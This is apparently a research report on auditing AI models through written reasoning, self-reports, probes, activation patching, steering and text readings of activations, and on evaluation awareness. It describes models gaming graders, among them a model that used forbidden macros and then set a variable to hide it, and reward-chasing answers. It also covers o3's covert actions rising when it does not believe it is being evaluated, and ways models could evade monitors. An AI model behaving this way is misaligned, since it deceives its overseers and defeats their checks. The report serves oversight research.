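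Auditors need a model's raw reasoning, which customers often don't get. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary spoils a matched-input test because the auditor can't tell whether the postcode was missing from the model's reasoning or only from the summary. Davies and Bearman would give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning, along with details of the model's architecture so that they can check whether it also reasons in some other way. Developers have reason to refuse, because competitors could train their own models on the text and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Restricting access to vetted auditors deals with much of this risk, and several developers have already shared raw reasoning from internal models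 with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for a pilot risk assessment.

An auditor who read the raw reasoning still wouldn't have learned about the penalty in Google's run. She would need the developer to disclose training pressure, and Davies and Bearman doubt that developers will, because training methods are commercially sensitive and outsiders often can't verify what a company tells them. They leave it out of their five priority disclosures and recommend instead that developers publish faithfulness scores from before and after post-training. A drop in the scores would reveal the damage while keeping the training method private. However, the scores cover only the factors tested, and a model might learn not to mention others. An auditor with outside-the-box access could do better by checking the reward code to see whether any reward score depended on the reasoning, at which stages and for how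 long. Since training on model-generated text can also increase controllability, she should ask where that text came from.

The third option is for developers to stop applying some kinds of pressure. Google gives its accident as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asked only that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. A complete ban on training the reasoning would go too far, because training can also make it more monitorable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable and rewarded them for reasoning that was informative about their own output, using the mutual information measure described above. Monitorability improved in all three. A rule against penalising particular content, such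 as mentions of shortcuts, would still allow this kind of training. Matched inputs would still be needed, because informative reasoning can omit a cause, as the biased loan model shows.

Limits on penalties won't help much if models stop needing to write out their reasoning, and whether they do depends on decisions about pre-training and architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks all leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has, how their models' skill at predicting text relates to what they can do without written reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues have proposed that developers report the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps, and have outsiders verify it.

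Developers can publish such figures without acting on them. OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Davies and Bearman take the episode as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. A regulator who wants auditors to be able to rely on written reasoning would probably have to attach a consequence to a bad result, such as requiring more internal access whenever recall on a standard set of factors falls below a stated level.

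## Testing whether a self-report comes from the state it describes

An auditor using matched inputs can check a model's stated reasons only for the factors she tests. To use its answers about other factors, she needs to know that they come from the states they describe, because otherwise they may be true only by coincidence.

### Causal links and privileged access

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it, even if the model inferred that state from its own writing, as in their sampling temperature example. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he correctly reports a fever, his temperature has helped cause his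 report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

One proposed test is whether a model has privileged access to its own state. Under this test, a model introspects only if it learns about its state through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the familiar human example of hunger, since people know they are hungry without having to observe their own behaviour.

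Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The judgments mostly followed the wording of the request. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", and models asked for a factual one nearly always answered "low", whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgment beat chance. The real temperature therefore had only a weak effect on the self-reports, and that effect came through text that another model could also read.

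A model can also pass the test for privileged access and fail the other. It might predict its own loan decisions better than any outsider could, by working out each decision internally and reporting the result, but its explanation of why it made them could still be invented.

Both tests are useful to an auditor, but the test of privileged access is much harder to pass when the outsider is an auditor who can read the activations than when it is another chatbot.

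### Predicting its own answers

The best-known early experiment on privileged access compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a given prompt would be an even number. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, on the same facts about Llama. Neither model could write out its reasoning first. On sets of prompts held back from training, Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did.

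In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to behave differently without giving it any new questions about itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour shifted towards the new behaviour, which is harder to explain if it had only memorised facts about how it used to behave.

Before training, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own behavior only from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models were also poor at predicting longer outputs, such as stories.

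*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to the comparison between models. Two models with different training data may differ in ways that make each one's own habits easier for it to predict, even without introspection. The behaviour-change experiment partly answers this objection, because predictions based on the model's old habits would have been wrong. A bigger limitation for an auditor is that these are predictions of outputs, which she can observe directly. For example, she can submit an application to see whether the bank's model would refuse it.

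### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closer to the auditor's question by asking models how much each factor counted. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options that differed on five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat and might care about its size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. They did not include the weights in the training data.

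The researchers analyzed new choices to estimate the weights each model was actually using, and these closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. They asked the models to report the weights in separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices. The models also couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

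They then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on new characters, such as Jean Valjean, whose preferences had not been trained into them, so the models relied on their existing assumptions about those characters.

| Correlation between reported weights and those in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
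| Original model, guessing the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80. At these levels, a report could help an auditor decide which factors to test first, but it couldn't confirm that a factor's weight is below some limit.

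They acknowledge that the reports may not involve introspection. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have taught the model to choose for Macbeth and, separately, to describe his tastes. Both would be accurate, but later training could change one without changing the other.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

One way to rule out separately learned descriptions is to change the model's state while it is running, so that training could not have taught it the answer. Lindsey did this in a study first published in October 2025. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added those numbers to its activations in one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected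 thought and what it was about.

If Lindsey had asked "What are you thinking about?", the injection could have made "bread" a likely next word. To answer that it detects a thought, the model needs some internal sign that its state is unusual. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. By the 3/n rule, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

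The 20% figure comes from the most favourable layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the most favourable strength. The model usually failed to detect weak injections. With strong ones it lost track of the question and, when the injected word was "dust", described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. When the injection came in a later layer, the model sometimes detected it only after the word had appeared in its reply. The explanation beforehand also helped. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection. A bank's auditor can't choose the layer or strength at which a postcode affects a decision, so she should expect the model to miss more than this experiment suggests.

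### Is the model only more inclined to answer yes?

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used stricter controls on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. But when Qwen received an injection and was asked whether a different model had received one, it answered "yes" at many layers as often as it did about itself. At one layer and injection strength, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump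 was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where Qwen rarely answered "yes" about another model, it answered "yes" more often about itself than to any of these control questions. So some of the apparent detection is a tendency to agree with such questions, but those layers also show a real signal.

The models were much worse at naming what had changed. At best, Qwen identified the injected concept correctly 13.9% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong answers that named a specific concept, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. When they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, correct naming fell sharply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that they name the right concept mainly because the injection makes them more likely to mention it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's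 account of human explanation. If the same is true of loan decisions, a model might correctly report that something odd had influenced it but name the wrong factor.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a fuller reply to the yes-bias objection by studying the mechanism behind detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B. If detection were just a push towards "yes", reversing the direction of an injection that caused it should stop the detection. The study injected the difference between two concepts and then its exact opposite, and both produced a report in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. It traced detection to internal features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that otherwise make the model answer "no".

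### A shallow signal may be enough

An auditor may learn little about the rest of the model even from a real signal. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple probe to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer.

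Early in pre-training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even on a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%. The disturbance therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model can succeed at the task by learning to detect that trace, without any general ability to inspect its own workings. The result also depended heavily on the set-up, since the finished model's score dropped to 37.7% when the disturbance came six layers later.

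Rubin and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out introspection, and they haven't shown that the model uses the same trace as the probe. But their result limits what success at such tasks can establish. It also shows again that a model can pass one test of introspection without passing the other. The model's answer depended on its internal state, but an outsider with access to the activations and some labelled examples could do better with a very simple probe, so an auditor with that access has little reason to ask the model.

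### Comparing the causes of the report and the behaviour

Injection experiments show that some disturbances can affect a model's self-report. Auditors care more about whether the process that produces a decision also produces the explanation. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for this directly. They repeated the experiment with characters' preferences on the open model Qwen3 32B, saved checkpoints, and never trained the model to report its weights.

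The model learned to follow the intended weights long before it could describe its choices accurately. At checkpoint 1,000, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor who tests a bank's model soon after retraining could therefore find new behaviour that the model's reports don't yet describe. In a later test on Google's Gemma 4 31B, however, accurate reports either appeared along with the behaviour or never appeared.

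The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. Both made choices well, but only the late-checkpoint model reported them accurately. For each model, the researchers used a form of patching to estimate how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to its choices and how much to its reports. They compared the two sets of contributions with a similarity score that is 1 when the same parts matter in the same proportions and about 0 when the two sets are unrelated.

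The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked there in the accurate reporters, but peaked at layer 49 in the others. One explanation is that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for the layers that put it into words. As a check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

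This is the best evidence so far that grounding leaves a physical trace, and the test doesn't require anyone to understand the reports. It can't yet establish whether an individual model's reports are grounded, because the scores in the two groups overlap. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, which gives true reports through a mechanism unrelated to the state it describes. The scores could also partly reflect other effects of longer training, because every accurate reporter came from the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the early checkpoint. A comparison of 100 characters within the early checkpoint, which avoids this problem, found only a weak correlation (0.197) between similarity and accuracy.

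### Training models to report better

If accurate self-reports can emerge by themselves, developers might also train for them. But training changes the model. If a developer records a model's behaviour and then trains the model to explain it, the trained model is slightly different and has learned to explain how the earlier version behaved.

In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that a model trained on explanations of its earlier behaviour can learn to describe its current behaviour instead. They gave Qwen3 8B questions with planted hints and trained it to say how its response would change if the hint were removed. The correct explanations were based on the model's behaviour before training, and a penalty discouraged its answers from drifting. The answers drifted anyway, and the explanations followed. On questions where the old and new behaviour called for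 different explanations, the model described its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgments of people's stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old model better.

The effect seems to require training explanations that mostly fit the model as it changes. When the researchers varied the share of explanations that were correct for the current model, the effect appeared at about 70% and was absent at 60%. It persisted when the explanations came from a Llama model, but accuracy about the model's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

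In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (July 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to report what influenced its answers. They inserted a word such as "secretly", or a hint such as a teacher's opinion, into a question. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed its answer, and for leaving it out if not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on question sets held back from training.

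A simpler method, also tested, was to train models on examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this, but their ordinary explanations still omitted the influence. An auditor can't assume that a model that answers direct questions well will also mention the influence without being asked.

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may not come from better reporting. The researchers measured only once, before training, which insertions mattered, so a model could raise its score by changing its decisions to fit those measurements. They didn't measure how much the decisions changed.

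### Better access or better wording

A model trained on thousands of correct explanations might learn a rule of thumb, such as "teachers' opinions usually sway me". It would score well without using any information about the particular decision it was explaining. To distinguish this from access to the state that the report describes, an auditor needs a case where the model's behaviour has changed in a way it couldn't infer from the explanation training.

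Guo and colleagues came close to this with nonsense questions about invented subjects. They trained a model to give particular answers to these questions, but never to explain those answers. It correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of them, and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A second model, which had the same explanation training but was not trained on the nonsense questions, explained the first model's behaviour no better than chance. Both models had learned the same style of explanation, so wording alone can't account for the difference.

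Access to one kind of cause doesn't seem to bring access to others. Cheah and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on teachers' opinions and similar hints. Training on hints didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The nonsense questions also kept the familiar format of a question with a hint. A bank that had trained its model to disclose the effect of managers' notes would have no grounds to claim that it also discloses the effect of postcodes.

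An auditor who has permission to fine-tune could run a stricter test. She starts with the bank's model after its explanation training, which should not have included postcodes. Using decisions alone, she trains one copy to favour Hillside and another to favour Dockside, then asks both how the postcode affected the same applications. If the copies report opposite effects that match their decisions, the reports follow the behaviour. If both give the same assurance, the explanation training improved only the wording. She should also give an outside model the same training decisions and check whether it can describe each copy as well as the copy describes itself.

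Training on decisions might still teach each copy a separate description of itself. To rule this out, she would have to alter the activations that carry the postcode during a single decision and check that the report changes too. Guo and colleagues tried a version of this by copying activations from one question to another. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected whenever both tasks depend on the same question, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than the 0.89 alone.

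### How far a report should change an auditor's mind

Suppose 10% of models like the bank's have a hidden postcode effect. Models with the effect report it 20% of the time, and models without it wrongly report it 1% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, 100 have the effect and 20 of those report it. Of the 900 without it, 9 report it anyway. So 20 of the 29 reports are correct, and a report raises the probability that a model has the effect from 10% to about 69%. The other 971 models don't report the effect, but 80 of them have it, so the absence of a report lowers the probability only to about 8%.

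The 20% and 1% resemble the results for Claude Opus 4.1, but noticing an injected word is a different task from reporting the cause of a loan decision, so the auditor would need to measure both rates on effects that she or someone else had planted. The second row of this table shows how much a small change in the false-alarm rate matters. The third row uses figures from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which weakening Gemma's trained tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

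| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |
| 20% | 3% | 43% | 8% |
| 63.8% | 7.3% | 49% | 4% |

Gemma's result also suggests that training causes some of the failures to report an injection. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where the models denied any injection. The middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more than in trials without an injection, but the last layers suppressed this shift. An auditor with access to the middle layers might recover a report that the model never made.

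Asking more questions adds less evidence when the answers are not independent. If they were independent, ten denials would lower the probability that the model uses postcodes from 10% to about 1.3%. But a model that has learned to deny using postcodes will probably do so all ten times, so the last nine answers add almost nothing. The same applies if the company has trained the model to be discreet.

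A self-report that a cause mattered can therefore justify investigating it, but the lack of such a report is very weak evidence that the cause had no effect. A self-report from the bank's model that the postcode mattered gives the auditor a good reason to test that application first, with matched inputs and, where she has the access, by altering the model's activations. She should still run the tests she had planned if the self-report is that the postcode didn't matter. When she cites a self-report in her findings, she should give the hit rate and false-alarm rate she measured for that kind of cause on that version of the model.

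## Establishing causes inside the model

An auditor who can read and alter a model's activations can look for causes without relying on what the model writes. A complete test has six steps:

1. State the suspected internal variable and the behaviour it should change, such as a trace of the postcode that raises the refusal rate.
2. Find a representation of the variable, meaning a pattern in the activations that varies with it.
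3. Test the reading on new data, including cases where the usual correlations don't hold.
4. Alter the representation and measure how much the behaviour changes.
5. Make a random or irrelevant alteration of the same size, and compare the two changes.
6. Report the scope of the result: the model version, the inputs, the layer and the size of the alteration.

It's tempting to stop once the reading works, but a working probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

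### Why an accurate probe can mislead

To build a simple probe, the auditor records the activations in one layer for a few hundred Dockside and a few hundred Hillside applications, averages each group, and subtracts the Hillside average from the Dockside average. The resulting list of numbers is a direction from a typical Hillside state towards a typical Dockside one. The probe measures how far a new application's activations lie along that direction.

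Suppose a simplified loan model computes two internal numbers, one for debt and one for the postcode, and only the debt number feeds into the decision. The model refuses 60% of applicants with high debt and 10% of those with low debt. If 60% of Dockside applicants and 20% of Hillside applicants have high debt, it refuses 40% of applicants from Dockside and 20% from Hillside. A probe can read the postcode from the activations with perfect accuracy, and its reading predicts refusals, yet the postcode number causes none of them. A real model might compute the postcode number for another purpose, such as addressing a letter to the applicant.

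An intervention shows the difference. Let *Y* be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, let *h* be the activations the auditor plans to change, and let *h′* be the values she puts in their place. The effect of the intervention is the difference in expected behaviour with and without it:

effect = E[*Y* | *h* replaced by *h′*] − E[*Y* | *h* left alone]

Here E means the average over applications and the model's random sampling, so for a yes-or-no decision the effect is the difference between two refusal rates.

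| Change to the Dockside applications | Refusals without it | Refusals with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the postcode number to Hillside | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Set the debt number to low | 40% | 10% | −30 points |

A probe can also track the wrong variable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a representation of being tested in six models. It trained probes on 200 real user conversations and 200 test questions, of which 100 were school mathematics problems and 100 were about common misconceptions. At the best layer, every model's probe scored above 0.7 AUROC, and a control with random probes indicated that this was not a generic property of the activations. The control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the probes partly detect mathematics problems. An auditor could check this by running the probes on real users' homework questions and on tests that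 look like ordinary conversation.

### Patching and steering

In activation patching, the auditor copies activations from one run of the model into another. She runs an application with the Hillside postcode, then runs it again with the Dockside postcode, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with those from the first run. Suppose the score for "refuse" minus the score for "approve" is -1 in the Hillside run and 1 in the Dockside run without the patch. If the patch lowers the Dockside result to 0.5, it has removed a quarter of the difference between the two runs. By repeating this at other layers and tokens, she can find where in the model the postcode affects the decision.

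Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, used patching on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it answered forced-choice questions about policy rules. On questions about how binding a rule was, patching the final token at layer 7 recovered about 20% of the lost margin for the correct answer (95% interval 3% to 40%), above the threshold of about 9% for counting a result. No layer passed on questions about who held authority, or on the questions about how binding a rule was when the prompt framed them differently. Yoo therefore reported a narrow, prompt-sensitive signal, probably close to where the model reads out its answer, rather than a general mechanism for understanding obligations.

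Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Lindsey's injected thoughts were a form of steering. Steering isolates one direction, whereas a patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that point. But a patch uses values the model itself produced. Strong steering can push the model into a state it would never reach on its own, and its output may become incoherent.

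The random control matters because any disturbance can change behaviour. If steering against the postcode direction lowers refusals from 40% to 33%, and steering by the same amount in random directions lowers them to 38% on average, only about 5 points of the 7-point drop are evidence about the postcode.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what the auditor has thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool without this restriction, built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes the activations at a single token and writes a few short passages of English. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activations match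 the originals.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% as large as with that guess, and the tools in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. This measure doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by another model.

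The tool helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the text readings referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. It's hard to see what probe would have led an auditor to suspect this.

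Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, an auditor can also use it to intervene on the model. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, the reading at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, with matching edits elsewhere, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the second line then rhymed with or ended in "mouse". So the reading had captured something that influenced the poem, though the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

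### Reading evaluation awareness

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. The suspected cause is an internal representation of being tested, which might affect whether the model misbehaves. Anthropic looked for this representation in Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's system card, the developer's published report on its abilities and safety tests. Another AI system played out long scenarios with the model, and Anthropic removed those that openly mentioned evaluation. Anthropic applied an activation verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, and a grader checked the resulting text for signs of evaluation awareness.

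The grader found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* reports from the card's chart that 6.5% of turns had only unstated awareness, 0.8% had only stated awareness, and 0.3% had both. Awareness was therefore stated in 1.1% of turns. The 0.8% that people usually quote as the stated rate leaves out the turns that had both kinds.

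These percentages depend heavily on whether one counts turns, conversations or full investigations. At least one sign of unstated awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations. It also appeared in a majority of full investigations, partly because some ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation more openly. As a control, Anthropic read about 2,700 turns from its staff's ordinary coding sessions and found signs in seven of them, or roughly 0.3%. Those sessions were less dramatic than the tests, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

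Anthropic also built a probe from matched prompts, some of which described the situation as a test. The probe was noisy, and its readings correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Anthropic was more confident in a result when both tools flagged the same transcript, but the weak correlation means at least one of them often misses or misreads what the other detects.

A separate figure of 16% often appears beside these. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for a test of whether a model takes destructive actions while coding. The model never stated during that test that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% in conversations from the public Claude service. These experiments used Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, and counted a transcript as aware if the text from any of 50 randomly chosen tokens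 showed awareness. The Mythos Preview analysis read one token per turn.

The share of transcripts counted as aware depends on the number of readings. If each reading independently had a 0.35% chance of showing awareness, 16% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 readings, but 50% would with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often or how strongly the model believes it is in a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage containing that statement.

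Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the readings changed as expected. Test transcripts generally produced more signs of awareness than real use did. Steering the model towards awareness raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered them. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same on every one, though some differences were within the noise. This is good evidence that the readings track something related to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show that evaluation awareness changes how the model behaves.

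### Changing evaluation awareness

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment from a joint project with OpenAI. Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that mattered to a task. Removing reasoning about being evaluated raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

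The starting rates differ, probably because evaluators can remove the reasoning only where the model has written it and insert it only where it hasn't. If so, o3 took covert actions about 24% of the time in both experiments when the reasoning was absent, and inserted reasoning had a weaker effect than reasoning the model had written itself. An auditor who repeats the experiment should also remove or insert an unrelated sentence, because any edit could change what the model writes next.

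Anthropic intervened on Mythos Preview's activations. It built three directions from contrasting prompts: one for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. It then steered against each direction at about the greatest strength that didn't make the output degenerate. As controls, it used directions built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it.

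Steering against the evaluation-related directions reduced stated awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse increased most, and the control directions had smaller or insignificant effects. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

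The result supports a causal effect, but that effect may not come through the belief the auditor cares about. The direction for behaving differently when observed came from prompts about an agent that does that, so suppressing it may also have changed how the model represents misconduct. Anthropic ran these experiments on an earlier version of the model, with slightly different scenarios, so an auditor can't combine their results with the 6.5% figure to estimate how much misconduct the final model's awareness prevented.

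| Result | Model | Kind of evidence | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated awareness alone in 0.8% of turns | Claude Mythos Preview | Reading | Replies and raw written reasoning |
| Unstated awareness alone in 6.5% of turns | Claude Mythos Preview | Reading | Activations, and a verbalizer trained for the model |
| Signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts of a destructive-coding test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reading | Activations, and a verbalizer trained for the model |
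| Covert actions up from 13.2% to 24.2% after removal | o3 | Intervention | Ability to edit the written reasoning and let the model continue |
| Covert actions down from 24.5% to 18.6% after insertion | o3 | Intervention | Ability to edit the written reasoning and let the model continue |
| Moderate rise in misaligned behaviour after steering | Early Claude Mythos Preview | Intervention | Ability to alter activations |

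An auditor could easily mistake a text reading of a model's internal state for proof of what caused its behaviour. In one of Anthropic's training transcripts, Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, then set an otherwise unused variable to claim that it hadn't. The verbalizer's text described a trick to mislead a grader, but Anthropic did not test whether the internal state it was reading caused the trick. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test in a toy setting. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text reading and steered the model with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they couldn't reproduce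 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### The access that Apollo Research and AVERI want

Apollo Research and AVERI argue that outside evaluators need deeper access because evaluation awareness undermines tests for loss of control over AI systems. At minimum, they want evaluators to have the model's raw written reasoning, its intermediate activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its models away from evaluation awareness during testing, they want outside evaluators to have an equivalent ability. More generally, they say outsiders should get whatever access the company's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company shows that it's unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

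They also recommend that evaluators assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box evaluation. That goes further than their evidence, since Anthropic found no sign of awareness in most of Mythos Preview's turns, and suppressing the related directions had limited effects on deception. The assumption is a reasonable precaution when auditing for deception or sabotage, given that o3's rate of covert actions nearly doubled, but it matters less when testing the bank's approval gap.

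The o3 experiment also needed less than full white-box access, since a company could let auditors edit a model's reasoning through an interface without exposing any activations. The argument for access to activations is that a model may be aware it is being evaluated without writing this down. That argument is likely to become more important as models do more without written reasoning. Anthropic reported in the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 that rates of evaluation awareness were still significant and that the model didn't always state it.

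Apollo Research expects activations to be harder to suppress through training than outputs. This is plausible, but a developer who rewarded a model for clean readings might teach it to evade the tool. The case for equal access is stronger because it depends less on predictions. When a company says its model stays safe even with evaluation awareness suppressed, outsiders can't repeat the experiment unless they can steer the model.

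### Plausible text that is false

Text readings can contain false claims. For the carrot couplet, one reading quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. An auditor can catch such an error by reading the input, but she can't check a claim about what the model was planning that way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some signs that a claim is reliable. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. These tests all concerned claims about the input, so the same signs may not work for claims about the model's reasoning.

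The reconstruction score doesn't settle the matter either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score measures how closely lists of numbers match, not whether statements are true. A false sentence about the right subject could help the reconstructor if it tends to occur with the right activations.

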